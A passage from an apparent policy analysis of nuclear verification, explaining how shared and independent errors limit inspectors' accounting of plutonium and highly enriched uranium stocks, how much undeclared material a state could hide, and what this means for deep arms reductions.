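A large producer therefore gains little by measuring each batch more carefully. For the state with 100 tonnes, halving the independent error would have reduced the standard error from 1.01 tonnes to 1.00, while halving the shared error would have reduced it to 0.52.

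### Where shared errors come from

Kutt, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Göttsche (2018), in *Understanding Uncertainties in Nuclear Archaeology*, sort the errors in a reconstruction of plutonium production by origin. Some come from the records, which may contain bad measurements or leave things out. Others come from inspectors' own measurements, the tables of nuclear data used to interpret them, and computer models that simplify the real reactor. Errors in the tables and models are especially likely to be shared across reactors, because inspectors would use the same tables for every reactor and often much the same model.

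One important figure of this kind is the amount of plutonium a reactor makes per unit of heat. Splitting atoms produces heat and also releases the neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium, so an inspector can estimate a reactor's plutonium output from a record of its heat output. Von Hippel compared declared American production with heat data that the government had released years earlier. For the first eight reactors at Hanford, the older of the two American production sites, the ratio was about 0.9 tonnes of plutonium per terawatt-day (a million megawatts of heat for one day). The physicist Alexander Glaser had separately calculated that it should be 0.87.

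Von Hippel reasonably calls this close agreement, but Hanford made 54.5 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, so a 3 per cent difference in the ratio changes the estimate by 1.8 tonnes. More years of heat records would not reduce this uncertainty, because the inspector would multiply every year's heat by the same ratio.

A wrong assumption about how a reactor was used can cause a far larger error. At the other site, Savannah River, the ratio was only 0.57, mainly because the operators used a large share of the neutrons to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. Savannah River produced 36 tonnes of plutonium, but an inspector who didn't know about the tritium and applied Glaser's ratio would have estimated about 55 tonnes.

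Shared errors also affect the records of waste. Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for warheads, sent its waste to Idaho for burial. In the 1950s and 1960s its staff had no good way to measure the plutonium inside a waste container. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) raises the estimate for plutonium in the 1954–1970 waste from 332 kg to 1,101 kg. The estimate rose for fifteen of the seventeen years. If the original errors had been independent, the estimates for roughly half the years should have fallen, and the total would have changed much less.

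### Why a smaller stock keeps the old error

Judging the uncertainty by the size of a state's present stock can be badly misleading. Suppose a state has produced 100 tonnes of plutonium, and inspectors know that total to within 2 tonnes. The state then destroys 90 tonnes while the inspectors watch and weigh. They should now expect it to have 10 tonnes left, still give or take 2 tonnes.

| | Before | After |
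|---|---|---|
| Expected stock | 100 t | 10 t |
| Uncertainty | ±2 t | ±2 t |
| Uncertainty as a share of the stock | 2% | 20% |
| Uncertainty in significant quantities | ±250 | ±250 |

The inspectors can weigh the remaining 10 tonnes of plutonium very precisely, but the uncertainty is in how much should remain. That depends on how much the reactors made decades ago, and weighing the present stock doesn't improve that estimate. An analyst who applied the original 2 per cent to the present stock would get ±0.2 tonnes, which is ten times too small.

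Real stocks also shrink in ways that inspectors did not watch, and each of these removals has its own error. If the errors are independent, their squares add as before. In the notation of Diakov's formula, with σ for the uncertainty of each entry:

σ(Z) = √(σ(P)² + σ(T)² + σ(W)² + σ(NW)²)

The honest state in the earlier example produced 100 tonnes, exploded 3 in tests, lost 7 to waste and put 20 into submarine fuel. If inspectors know production to within 2 per cent, the tests to within 10, the waste to within 30 and the fuel to within 1, the errors are 2.0, 0.3, 2.1 and 0.2 tonnes. Combined, they give an expected stock of 70 tonnes, plus or minus 2.9. Waste was only 7 per cent of production, but it adds slightly more uncertainty than production does because nobody measured it well.

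Inspectors may be much less certain about removals than the state is. In the lecture slides *Verification issues*, Acton lists the material that outsiders could not verify with any accuracy because the state has exploded it, burnt it in reactors or lost it in waste, or because it has decayed. For the United States, this totals more than 3.4 tonnes of plutonium and more than 10 tonnes of HEU. The American government may have good figures for much of this material, but a foreign inspector would have to take them largely on trust.

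### The American plutonium account

The American plutonium records give the fullest picture of how large these errors are. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of its 1996 account, gives an inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes, about 2.5 per cent of all the plutonium the government had produced or acquired. By the 2012 update the difference had fallen to 2.4 tonnes, mostly because workers emptying and closing old buildings recovered plutonium that the accounts had treated as missing, 0.3 tonnes at Rocky Flats and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford.

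Of the remaining 2.4 tonnes, 1.1 arose at Hanford and 0.9 at Rocky Flats. The U.S. Department of Energy noted in 1996 that the sites that handled the most plutonium had the largest differences, and took this as a sign that measurement and ordinary operations had caused them. Errors that grow with throughput would produce this pattern. It is weak evidence against theft, though, because the busiest sites also had the most plutonium to steal. Better evidence is that the Department and its contractors investigated the differences as they arose and checked them against security breaches.

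Waste probably explains much of the difference. If a plant throws away 10 kg of plutonium and records only 3 kg, its books will show 7 kg that nobody can find. The 1996 account listed 3.4 tonnes as removed to waste, while a separate inventory of the waste found 3.9 tonnes. Hanford accounted for 0.4 tonnes of this gap, and the U.S. Department of Energy could not tell whether the site had counted some plutonium twice or thrown it out without recording it. If the site had thrown it out unrecorded, that plutonium would already have been part of the inventory difference.

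Alvarez (2011), in *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, gives a much higher figure of 12.7 tonnes, more than a tenth of all the plutonium the United States had made or acquired. A good part of the increase from 3.4 to 12.7 tonnes came from a change of plan rather than a correction of earlier measurements. During the Cold War, plants kept residues that contained plutonium so that they could extract it later. When the Department no longer needed the plutonium, it reclassified the residues as waste. Alvarez attributes more than 3.7 tonnes of the increase to this reclassification. Measured from the waste inventory of 3.9 tonnes that Alvarez uses in his site-by-site comparison, at most about 5 tonnes of the increase can be due to better measurement.

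The Department's 2012 estimate was 9.7 tonnes. It attributed 4.4 tonnes of the increase to newly discarded material and only about 1.4 tonnes to corrections and omissions in the older figures. Hanford accounts for roughly half of the difference from Alvarez's estimate. Alvarez put about 4.0 tonnes in Hanford's waste, while the Department counted 2.1 tonnes still at the site and 0.5 tonnes already moved to a repository in New Mexico. The two counts cover slightly different material because Alvarez included all the waste that the Department planned to send to the repository, only about half of which had arrived.

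Even on the lower estimate, the Department had understated its old waste by 1.4 tonnes, or 175 significant quantities, and the records for particular places could be less accurate still. One trench at Hanford received liquid waste from 1955 to 1962. According to Alvarez, operating records showed that this waste contained about 27 kg of plutonium. In the late 1970s workers removed 58 kg from the top 30 centimetres of soil alone, and samples suggested that the trench might have held as much as 150 kg.

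Corrections to the waste figure also affect other entries in the balance. The U.S. Department of Energy expects the additional 769 kg of waste from Rocky Flats to cancel most of that site's inventory difference, although it had not yet made the adjustment in its 2012 table. But if old waste across the country held much more than 2.4 tonnes of unrecorded plutonium, the total accounted for would exceed the reactors' reported production. The government would then have to raise its production figure, and Alvarez expects a small increase. The errors in production and waste are therefore not fully independent, although the simple formula assumes they are.

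In December 1993 the Secretary of Energy announced a preliminary total for plutonium production at Hanford, which was then raised by about 1.5 tonnes on the basis of records at the Department's headquarters. The contractor, Westinghouse Hanford Company, recalculated production from the reactors' heat output and compared the result with the accounts. Its report, *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors*, found that the calculations consistently supported the headquarters figure of 67.4 tonnes. The preliminary total had therefore been about 2 per cent too low, even though the Department owned the reactors and had all the records.

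### What accuracy inspectors could expect

The National Research Council judges that the accounting uncertainty is unlikely to be smaller than 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for HEU, even after an exhaustive examination of the records and a thorough physical inventory. It based these figures on expert judgement rather than a formula, and took into account the American inventory difference of 2.5 per cent.

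Outside analysts, who have no inspectors, estimate HEU stocks less precisely. Podvig and colleagues put the world's HEU stock at the end of 2014 at 1,370 tonnes, plus or minus 125. Most of that 9 per cent uncertainty comes from Russia. They put the stock of separated plutonium at 506 tonnes, plus or minus 10, or about 2 per cent. But over half of that plutonium was civilian, and its owners declare most of it.

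Graphite reactors offer the best physical check on a plutonium declaration. Inspectors can apply a version of Fetter's technique to traces of titanium in the graphite, because neutrons gradually change the ratio of titanium isotopes. A laboratory can measure this ratio very accurately in a small sample. Since only the ratio matters, inspectors don't have to know how much titanium the graphite originally contained. Estimating the plutonium made in the whole core from the neutron exposure at a few sampled points requires a computer model of the reactor.

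The National Research Council cites an error as low as 2 per cent, assuming physicists first measure more accurately how readily titanium absorbs neutrons. A test between 1995 and 1997 at Trawsfynydd, a British nuclear power station, was less precise. Acton reports that it gave an estimate of 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, plus or minus 0.19 tonnes, or about 5 per cent. The central estimate was within 100 kg of the accepted figure.

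Hanford produced 67.4 tonnes of plutonium, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*, and Westinghouse confirmed that figure. An error of 2 per cent would leave about 1.3 tonnes in doubt, or nearly 170 significant quantities. The National Research Council calculates about 1.5 tonnes for the same percentage error because it gives production as 76.4 tonnes, probably with two digits transposed.

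This assumes that the error is the same at all nine Hanford reactors. If each reactor had an independent error of 2 per cent and they had all made similar amounts, the error in the total would be a third as large, about 0.45 tonnes. But the accuracy of the method depends on the titanium data, and a mistake there would bias all nine estimates in the same direction.

Of the 45 plutonium production reactors Acton counts worldwide, 34 used graphite and 11 used heavy water, so the latter have no graphite to sample. Graphite sampling would work well for Russia, where thirteen graphite reactors made essentially all the plutonium. In the United States, it would leave out the 36 tonnes produced by Savannah River's heavy-water reactors. When the National Research Council reported in 2005, nobody had developed a comparable technique for heavy-water reactors, and the Council expected any such technique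 to be less accurate.

HEU production is even harder to verify. Inspectors can in principle calculate it from the tails, as they tried to do in South Africa, but the American tails came to about 500,000 tonnes in some 60,000 cylinders. If inspectors misjudged the average share of uranium-235 in them by 0.01 percentage points, their estimate would be off by 50 tonnes of uranium-235, or 2,000 significant quantities. In South Africa, the error in this share was seven times larger. The American plants had also used recycled uranium as feed and made reactor fuel as well as HEU, and some of the tails had gone into tank armour and ammunition. The National Research Council concluded that a full survey would be very costly and probably too inaccurate to be useful, though it thought inspectors could use a random sample of cylinders to check the operating records.

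Von Hippel tried a broader balance, using the government's purchases of natural uranium. These contained about 1,800 tonnes of uranium-235, of which about 305 remained in unused material at the end of the Cold War, leaving 1,495 tonnes to explain. Declared HEU, reactor consumption and the tails together accounted for an estimated 1,469. Von Hippel remarks that the match is better than one should expect, and it is a good reason to think that the American declaration contains no gross falsehood. Yet the remaining gap of 26 tonnes, less than 2 per cent, is more than 1,000 significant quantities.

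A newer method might eventually narrow the uncertainty for HEU. Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, look for evidence of past enrichment in the gaskets that seal an enrichment plant's pipes. These are often made of PTFE, the plastic used in non-stick pans. Uranium gas gives off alpha particles, which break the long molecules near the surface of the plastic. When the damaged plastic is melted, it releases more heat as it solidifies again. The researchers used an accelerator to give PTFE samples doses similar to those expected in a plant. They estimate that fresh PTFE releases 18.9 joules per gram, compared with 20.5 after a plant has made 5 per cent enriched fuel and 27.3 after it has made 90 per cent enriched uranium for a weapon.

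They did not test gaskets from a working plant. An inspector could not tell from a single gasket whether the plant had made a little HEU or about 280 times as much reactor fuel, though a second gasket from another part of the plant could distinguish the two. Their calculations are for centrifuges, but most existing weapon-grade uranium came from gaseous diffusion, an older technology that works at higher pressure. And a method that can detect one weapon's worth of HEU in a small plant will not necessarily measure hundreds of tonnes to within one weapon's worth.

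### The floors applied to each country

The National Research Council applied its two percentages to estimates of each country's stocks from 2004 and expressed the results in significant quantities. It rounded the figures, so the columns do not always add up.

| Country | Total | 4% of HEU stock | 2% of plutonium stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,000 | 1,700 | 400 |
| United States | 1,400 | 1,100 | 250 |
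| France | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| China | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 2 | – |
| India and Israel (each) | 1 | – | 1 |
| North Korea | under 1 | – | under 1 |

The same percentages give a margin of error of one or two significant quantities in a small programme and well over a thousand in Russia and the United States. A state could safely hide considerably less than its margin of error.

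The table applies the percentages to inventories, but the errors come from past production and removals. This makes little difference for American plutonium, because the United States still has most of what it made. Two per cent of the 111.7 tonnes it had produced and acquired by 2009 is about 280 significant quantities, compared with 250 in the table.

The difference is larger for American HEU. Four per cent of the 850 tonnes produced is 34 tonnes, or 1,360 significant quantities, compared with 1,100 in the table. The method also lowers the estimated uncertainty whenever the stock shrinks. Podvig and colleagues list an American HEU stock of 599 tonnes at the end of 2014, and 4 per cent of that is only about 960 significant quantities. But diluting HEU or burning it in submarines does not make the production records of the 1950s more accurate. The table's figures are therefore probably too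 low for a country that has got rid of much of its material, and they would become more misleading with each further reduction.

### How far the rule holds

Inventory differences give a rough test of whether errors grow in proportion to the amount of material. Acton presents the American and British accounts side by side.

| Account | Stock according to records (t) | Measured stock (t) | Difference (t) | Difference as a share of records |
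|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium | 102.3 | 99.5 | 2.8 missing | 2.7% |
| US HEU | 623.5 | 620.3 | 3.2 missing | 0.5% |
| UK plutonium | 3.22 | 3.51 | 0.29 surplus | 9.0% |
| UK HEU | 21.64 | 21.86 | 0.22 surplus | 1.0% |

The American plutonium stock was about 32 times as large as the British one, and the difference was about 10 times as large. For HEU, the stock was 29 times as large and the difference 15 times. In both cases the difference grew more slowly than the stock but faster than its square root, as one would expect if some errors were shared and others independent. These four figures support the view that larger programmes have larger differences in tonnes but often smaller ones as a percentage of the stock, though they are too few to establish a law and each is partly a matter of luck.

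The National Research Council, writing before the US government released its HEU account, expected inventory differences to be even larger for HEU than for plutonium. The American HEU difference was slightly larger in tonnes but far smaller as a percentage. This is a reason to treat the 4 per cent floor as a cautious estimate, but it does not refute it. An inventory difference is a net figure, so a surplus at one plant can hide a shortage at another. If the same faulty instrument measured material both when it was made and when it was in store, its error would not appear in the difference. Inspectors who don't trust a state's own measurements would also have to rely on less direct evidence.

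Proportionality also assumes that a state measured its material equally well throughout. In its 1996 account, the Department places 68 per cent of the plutonium inventory difference before the late 1960s, and explains that instruments and reactor calculations were less accurate then. But the United States also made most of its plutonium in those years, so the 68 per cent share doesn't prove that the early records were much worse. Production peaked in 1964, and nine of the fourteen production reactors closed between 1964 and 1971. By von Hippel's figures, Savannah River had made 17.4 tonnes by 1968. If all 54.5 tonnes of Hanford's weapon-grade plutonium are also counted as made by then, which somewhat overstates the early total, the early period accounts for about 70 per cent of national production, and the inventory difference per tonne may have been about the same before and after.

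The Rocky Flats waste figures are clearer evidence that measurement improved. The revised figure for 1960 is sixteen times the original, for 1966 about five times, and for 1970 about two and a half times. Modern plants can do better still. Acton puts material unaccounted for at Sellafield, the main British reprocessing site, at 0.5 per cent.

Where measurement has improved this much, total production is a poor guide to uncertainty. Suppose a state made 70 tonnes of plutonium early on with a shared error of 1.5 per cent, and another 30 tonnes later with an independent shared error of 0.3 per cent. The early production contributes an error of 1.05 tonnes and the later production 0.09 tonnes. Because the two errors are independent, they combine in quadrature to about 1.05 tonnes, so the later production adds almost nothing to the uncertainty. A second state that made all 100 tonnes with the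 better methods would have an error of only 0.3 tonnes. To estimate the uncertainty, an inspector needs to know when the state made its material and how it measured it, as well as how much it made.

Later work can also reduce an old error, as the recovery of plutonium from the walls and pipes of Rocky Flats did. Göttsche argues in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* that inspectors should combine operating records, samples from reactors and waste, and measurements of the present stock in one statistical analysis. Suppose two independent methods each give a production total to within 2 per cent. Their average is accurate to about 1.4 per cent, which for a state with 100 tonnes would cut the uncertainty from 2 tonnes to 1.4. Four such methods would cut it to 1 tonne. But the methods must be independent. If inspectors calculate production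 once from a reactor's heat log and once from graphite samples, but use the same log to build their model of the reactor, a mistake in the log can distort both results.

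## How much undeclared material could go unnoticed, and what that means for deep nuclear cuts

The amount of plutonium a state could hide with confidence is roughly a fifth of the uncertainty in inspectors' accounting. The National Research Council calls it a common misperception that a state could hide as much as the full uncertainty. If inspectors know the stock only to within 2 tonnes, a state that kept back 2 tonnes would have only an even chance of passing their test. For the largest nuclear powers, however, a fifth of the uncertainty is still enough for several hundred weapons.

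### The chance of detection

In the Council's example, a state has 100 tonnes of material, and inspectors can estimate its stock to within 2 tonnes. This accounting uncertainty of 2 tonnes is two standard errors, so one standard error is 1 tonne. If many teams of inspectors made the estimate independently, their results would form a bell curve around 100 tonnes, with about two-thirds between 99 and 101 tonnes and about 95 per cent between 98 and 102.

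The inspectors object if the declared stock is more than 2 tonnes below their estimate. If the state has 100 tonnes but hides 0.4 and declares 99.6, they will object only if their estimate is above 101.6 tonnes, which is 1.6 standard errors above the true stock. The omission therefore goes undetected about 94 per cent of the time.

If the state hides 2 tonnes, it declares 98, and the inspectors object whenever their estimate is above 100. The estimate is as likely to be above 100 as below it, so the chance of escape is 50 per cent. If the state hides 4 tonnes, it declares 96 and escapes only if the estimate is below 98, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. In general:

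chance of escape = Φ(2 − h/σ)

Here h is the hidden amount, σ is the standard error, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard errors above its centre.

| Hidden (t) | Declared (t) | Inspectors object if their estimate exceeds (t) | Chance of escape | Weapons, at 4 kg of plutonium each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 102 | 98% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 99.6 | 101.6 | 94% | 100 |
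| 1 | 99 | 101 | 84% | 250 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 50% | 500 |
| 3 | 97 | 99 | 16% | 750 |
| 4 | 96 | 98 | 2% | 1,000 |

The honest state in the top row fails the test 2 per cent of the time. Inspectors could catch more omissions by objecting to smaller shortfalls, but they would also accuse honest states more often. If they objected to any shortfall of more than 1 tonne, an omission of 2 tonnes would go undetected 16 per cent of the time instead of 50. But an honest state would fail 16 per cent of the time, and an omission of 0.4 tonnes would still go undetected 73 per cent of the time. Under either rule, an objection can only begin an investigation, as it did in South Africa.

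How much a government would dare to hide depends on the risk it is willing to run, so a fifth of the uncertainty is not a natural limit either. A government willing to accept a one-in-six chance of an objection could hide 1 tonne, or half the uncertainty. One that expected exposure to wreck the treaty might not risk hiding even 0.4 tonnes, a fifth of the uncertainty, because that would raise the chance of an objection from about 2 per cent to over 5 per cent.

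### Bias and suspicion

The calculation assumes the inspectors' estimates are right on average. The National Research Council thinks some bias is inevitable and its size is hard to judge. The ±2 tonnes can allow for shared errors that inspectors know about, such as doubtful nuclear data, but not for an error that nobody suspects. If a faulty reactor model makes every estimate 1 tonne too low, an omission of 2 tonnes goes unnoticed 84 per cent of the time. If the model makes every estimate 1 tonne too high, the same omission goes unnoticed only 16 per cent of the time, but an honest state fails just as often as it would under the stricter rule.

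A government that planned to cheat would not know which way the inspectors' estimate was biased or how large their margin of error would be, because the margin depends on the records they obtain and the measurements they make. If it expected a margin of ±2 tonnes and hid 1 tonne, it would count on an 84 per cent chance of going undetected. If the inspectors then achieved ±1 tonne, the real chance would be 50 per cent.

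Other governments' conclusions from the test depend on what they believed beforehand. Suppose they think there is a 1 per cent chance that the state has hidden 2 tonnes, and otherwise assume it is honest. If the state fails the test, the probability that it is cheating rises to only 18 per cent, because honest states also fail occasionally and are much more common. If they had put the chance at 50 per cent, perhaps because of other suspicious behaviour, the same failure would raise it to 96 per cent.

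Passing the test does less to change a rival's suspicions. A government that thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a 2-tonne omission would still put the chance at 34 per cent after a pass. For a 0.4-tonne omission, a pass would lower its estimate only from 50 per cent to 49. So although accounting can expose a large fraud, a pass would do little to reassure a rival worried about a small one.

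### What each country could hide

The National Research Council combined the one-fifth rule with its estimates of the accounting uncertainty in each country. It also allowed for experienced weapon makers' ability to get more than one weapon from a significant quantity. The table's middle columns approximate this calculation by assuming that each significant quantity makes two weapons, which matches 4 kg of plutonium per weapon and is slightly generous for HEU.

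| Country | One-fifth of the uncertainty (significant quantities) | Weapons, at two per significant quantity | The Council's judgement (weapons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 400 | 800 | Several hundred |
| United States | 280 | 560 | Several hundred |
| France | 12 | 24 | One or two dozen |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 20 | One or two dozen |
| China | 8 | 16 | One or two dozen |
| Pakistan | 0.4 | About 1 | At most one or two |
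| India and Israel (each) | 0.2 | Under 1 | At most one or two |

These figures add the uncertainty for plutonium to that for HEU, but inspectors would test the two materials separately. A state that hid an amount of each equal to a fifth of its uncertainty would have to pass both tests. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing both is about 89 per cent rather than 94.

The judgement dates from 2005, and some of the stocks have changed a lot since. The United States has disposed of much HEU, but that doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much it produced. The uncertainty about Pakistan's stock has grown because Pakistan has kept producing fissile material. IPFM's tables accompanying Kristensen and Korda's chapter put that stock at about 5.5 tonnes of HEU and 0.62 tonnes of plutonium. Using the Council's percentages, the uncertainty is now about 10 significant quantities instead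 of 2, and Pakistan could probably hide enough material for about four weapons.

### Informants and intelligence

All these amounts refer to detection by accounting alone. The National Research Council stresses that the real chance of discovery would be higher, because informants, foreign intelligence or a state's own archives could also reveal a secret stock.

Satellites would probably pose little risk to a state hiding fissile material it had already made. The state could store enough for hundreds of weapons in a house-sized building that needs few staff and can look like any other warehouse. Even without shielding, the radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, and the state could move the material in ordinary vans. Secret production is much easier to spot. A reactor that makes ten significant quantities of plutonium a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a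 small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect it.

A 2006 summary of the National Research Council's study says American intelligence discovered nine countries' weapons programmes before those countries had produced significant quantities of material. That is generous in Iraq's case, because the scale of its programme became clear only after the Gulf War. The summary also acknowledges that a state with a hidden stock of material would be much more likely to assemble new weapons undetected.

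The Council considers a leak the surest way to find a hidden store, and points out that even Iraq and North Korea have had high-level defectors. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme, and Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project passed on many of its technical secrets. Inspectors can ask for confidential interviews with people who are likely to know about hidden material. A treaty could also oblige each state to criminalise secret weapons work, require its citizens to report it to an international commission, and protect those who do. Supporters call this "societal verification".

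The risk of a leak builds up over time. Suppose 20 people know about a hidden store, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that nobody has talked after ten years is only 13 per cent. But if each person's chance is 0.1 per cent a year, it is 82 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows which is nearer the truth. A government would choose the 20 people for their loyalty, but it could never be sure of them.

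A state hiding finished weapons would also risk being caught through its records, which it would have to falsify to show that it had never assembled the weapons, or had dismantled or exploded them. Proof of forgery would be much more damaging than a gap in the accounts, for which a state can usually offer an innocent explanation. Tags would also make a violation harder to explain away. If every declared container carried one, a single untagged container would be direct evidence of a violation. Without a tagging system, the state could claim that it had moved the container recently and that the paperwork was late.

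### Stocks and arsenals in 2026

Several hundred weapons' worth of material is alarming by itself, but small compared with what the largest powers already have. The next table uses Kristensen and Korda's figures for warheads in January 2026, including retired ones, and IPFM's figures for material at the start of 2025. The last column assumes 15 kg of HEU or 4 kg of plutonium per weapon.

| Country | Warheads | HEU in or available for weapons (t) | Plutonium in or available for weapons (t) | Weapons the material could make |
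|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 672 | 88 | 67,000 |
| United States | 5,042 | 361 | 38.4 | 34,000 |
| China | 620 | 14 | 2.9 | 1,700 |
| France | 370 | 25 | 6 | 3,200 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 22 | 3.2 | 2,300 |
| India | 190 | – | 0.73 | 180 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 5.5 | 0.62 | 520 |
| Israel | 90 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 240 |
| North Korea | 60 | Uncertain | 0.04 | At least 90 |

The last column is rough. It gives India slightly fewer weapons than it probably has, and the North Korean figure is Kristensen and Korda's own, but the contrast in scale is clear. Russia has enough material for about 67,000 weapons, so secret material for a few hundred more would add about 1 per cent to what it could build. A hidden stock becomes useful only when a treaty limits how much material a state may keep for weapons.

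Outsiders are also much less certain now than they would be after an inspection. The estimate for France is 25 tonnes of HEU, with a margin of 6 tonnes. But a 2014 analysis cited in the same tables suggests that the French enrichment plant at Pierrelatte was smaller and ran for less time than others had assumed, and that France has only 6 to 10 tonnes. The difference is at least 15 tonnes, enough for 1,000 weapons, or nearly three times the French arsenal. Even an imperfect inspection of a French declaration would resolve most of this difference.

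As of mid-2026, no such limits were expected. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired without a successor. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that the NPT review conference in May ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. In March, President Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in French warheads and that France would stop publishing how many it has. SIPRI expects the global number of warheads to start rising soon, as the United States and Russia dismantle fewer old ones and states deploy more new ones.

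Efforts to get rid of surplus material have stalled as well. According to IPFM, the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the plutonium to industry. In October, Russia formally left the two countries' agreement to dispose of such material. France says it will make new weapons, if necessary, from material it recovered when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s.

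Russia promised not to use 25 tonnes of its former weapon plutonium for military purposes, but a Russian law of October 2025 may have cancelled that promise, according to IPFM's notes to the same tables. The 25 tonnes is enough for more than 6,000 weapons, far more than Russia could expect to conceal within the margin of accounting error.

### When the uncertainty is as large as the arsenal

Accounting errors would matter more if governments returned to disarmament. As they lowered the number of permitted warheads, the uncertainty about past production would stay roughly the same, so an error that was negligible beside thousands of warheads could eventually equal the whole permitted arsenal.

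Suppose the accounting uncertainty for one state is equivalent to 300 weapons. By the Council's rule, the state would have a 94 per cent chance of hiding enough material for 60 weapons undetected, an even chance for 300, and about a 2 per cent chance for 600. The table shows how far each amount would take the state above various treaty limits if it turned all the hidden material into weapons.

| Warheads permitted | 60 hidden | 300 hidden | 600 hidden |
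|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.5% over | 7.5% over | 15% over |
| 1,000 | 6% over | 30% over | 60% over |
| 300 | 20% over | 100% over | 200% over |
| 0 | 60 against none | 300 against none | 600 against none |

A limit of 4,000 warheads is close to the present American and Russian military stockpiles, which Kristensen and Korda put at 3,700 and 4,400. An extra 300 weapons would hardly change the balance at that level, but would double a state's arsenal if the limit were 300.

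The table shows that a cautious cheat could rely on hiding only 60 weapons, but a cautious rival could be almost certain beforehand only that the inspection would catch an omission of 600 or more. If the inspectors' estimate then matches the declaration exactly, an omission of more than 300 becomes unlikely. The rival would still have to plan for several times as many hidden weapons as a sensible cheat would dare to keep. An honest state could face this suspicion too, and its rivals might refuse further cuts even though it had hidden nothing.

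Göttsche makes a similar argument in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. He expects that once the United States has reduced its arsenal to hundreds of warheads, the uncertainty about its fissile material might be equivalent to a similar number of warheads. As long as governments rely on deterrence, their negotiators will want to keep forces balanced at each stage of reductions, and a state that had understated its material could later gain an advantage. Speculation about missing material, enough for hundreds of weapons, could therefore make deep cuts very hard to achieve.

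Göttsche illustrates this with a state that has 300 weapons and enough material for 1,000 more, plus or minus 300. In his example the known material is a bigger problem than the uncertainty, because the state could more than quadruple its arsenal without hiding anything. But taking that material out of monitored stores would warn other governments, while using a secret stock would not. Even if a treaty required the state to dispose of the known material, the uncertainty of 300 weapons' worth would remain.

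The real figure would depend on how accurate the accounts are. Diakov, in the collection by Podvig and colleagues, considers an error of only 1 per cent in HEU. By his figures, the United States has produced about 800 tonnes and Russia about 1,200, so the error would be 8 and 12 tonnes respectively. He equates these amounts with 400–600 weapons, which implies 20 kg per weapon. At 15 kg per weapon, they would be enough for 530–800. An error of 1 per cent is optimistic, since the National Research Council doubted that inspectors could do better than 4 per cent for HEU.

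Less material is in doubt in a small programme, but a few weapons matter more there. Göttsche takes a very rough estimate for North Korea of 35 kg of plutonium and 750 kg of HEU, and assumes errors of up to 10 per cent for plutonium and 20 per cent for HEU. That leaves up to 3.5 kg of plutonium and 150 kg of HEU in doubt, enough for about seven warheads at 5 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of HEU each.

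North Korea's stock has probably grown since he made this estimate. His figures imply material for 37 warheads, whereas Kristensen and Korda now think it may have enough for at least 90. If the percentages and the mix of materials stayed the same, the uncertainty would be about 16 warheads. North Korea's neighbours might accept that uncertainty in an agreement that let it keep 60 warheads, but 16 hidden warheads would defeat the purpose of an agreement that required it to disarm completely.

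Accounting could still be useful there, because there is no reliable way to find undeclared warheads. If inspectors knew how much material North Korea had produced, and how much it had used up or stored elsewhere, they could at least calculate the largest number of warheads it could have. Göttsche thinks inspectors should aim to rule out a militarily significant number, since they usually won't be able to rule out one or two.

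### Material and usable weapons

One objection to these comparisons is that they treat material as if it were weapons. A state with 5 tonnes of secret HEU still has to shape it into components, assemble the warheads, and find missiles or aircraft to carry them. Each step involves more people and gives intelligence agencies something else to look for. Hidden material is less useful in a crisis than an equal amount in deployed warheads.

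This is a good reason not to treat 300 weapons' worth of material as 300 weapons, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. The National Research Council notes that weapon plants are distinctive mainly because of their safety features, such as the special cells at the main American assembly plant that would contain an accidental explosion. A state that accepted more danger to its workers could use less conspicuous buildings. It could also avoid having to build weapons by keeping back finished warheads, which the Council calls the most straightforward way to cheat. These warheads would occasionally need new batteries and tritium, which technicians could supply without attracting attention.

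A state with secret warheads might not need secret missiles either. The United States has 400 land-based missiles carrying one warhead each, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it keeps another 400 warheads in store for them. Half of the missiles can carry up to three warheads. A state in a similar position could put undeclared warheads of an existing type on its declared missiles. Negotiators could reduce this risk by limiting missiles and the number of warheads each can carry, as well as the warheads themselves. Missiles are much easier to count than lumps of metal. Such limits would slow a state that tried to use its hidden stock, even if inspectors never found it.

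Dismantling weapons also produces evidence about those that remain. In the National Research Council's example, a state declares 500 kg of plutonium in 100 weapons. If the weapons are all of one type, and the state dismantles 50 and hands over 250 kg, inspectors can be reasonably confident that the other 50 contain the remaining 250 kg. Cuts would reduce doubt about the declared warheads, but they would not improve the estimate of how much plutonium the state originally produced.

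### How much doubt is tolerable

The uncertainty matters most at zero nuclear weapons, where even a few secret weapons would make their owner the only nuclear power. Acton asks how small the uncertainty would really have to be then, and whether effective enforcement could make up for imperfect verification, but he doesn't answer either question.

South Africa, which gave up all its weapons, is one precedent. The IAEA accepted its declaration with a margin of up to 25 kg of HEU, enough for one or two advanced weapons. Knowing American HEU production to within 25 kg would require an accuracy of about 0.003 per cent, and no known method comes close. South Africa was also an easy case. Five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals when it disarmed, so one hidden bomb would not have given it a nuclear monopoly.

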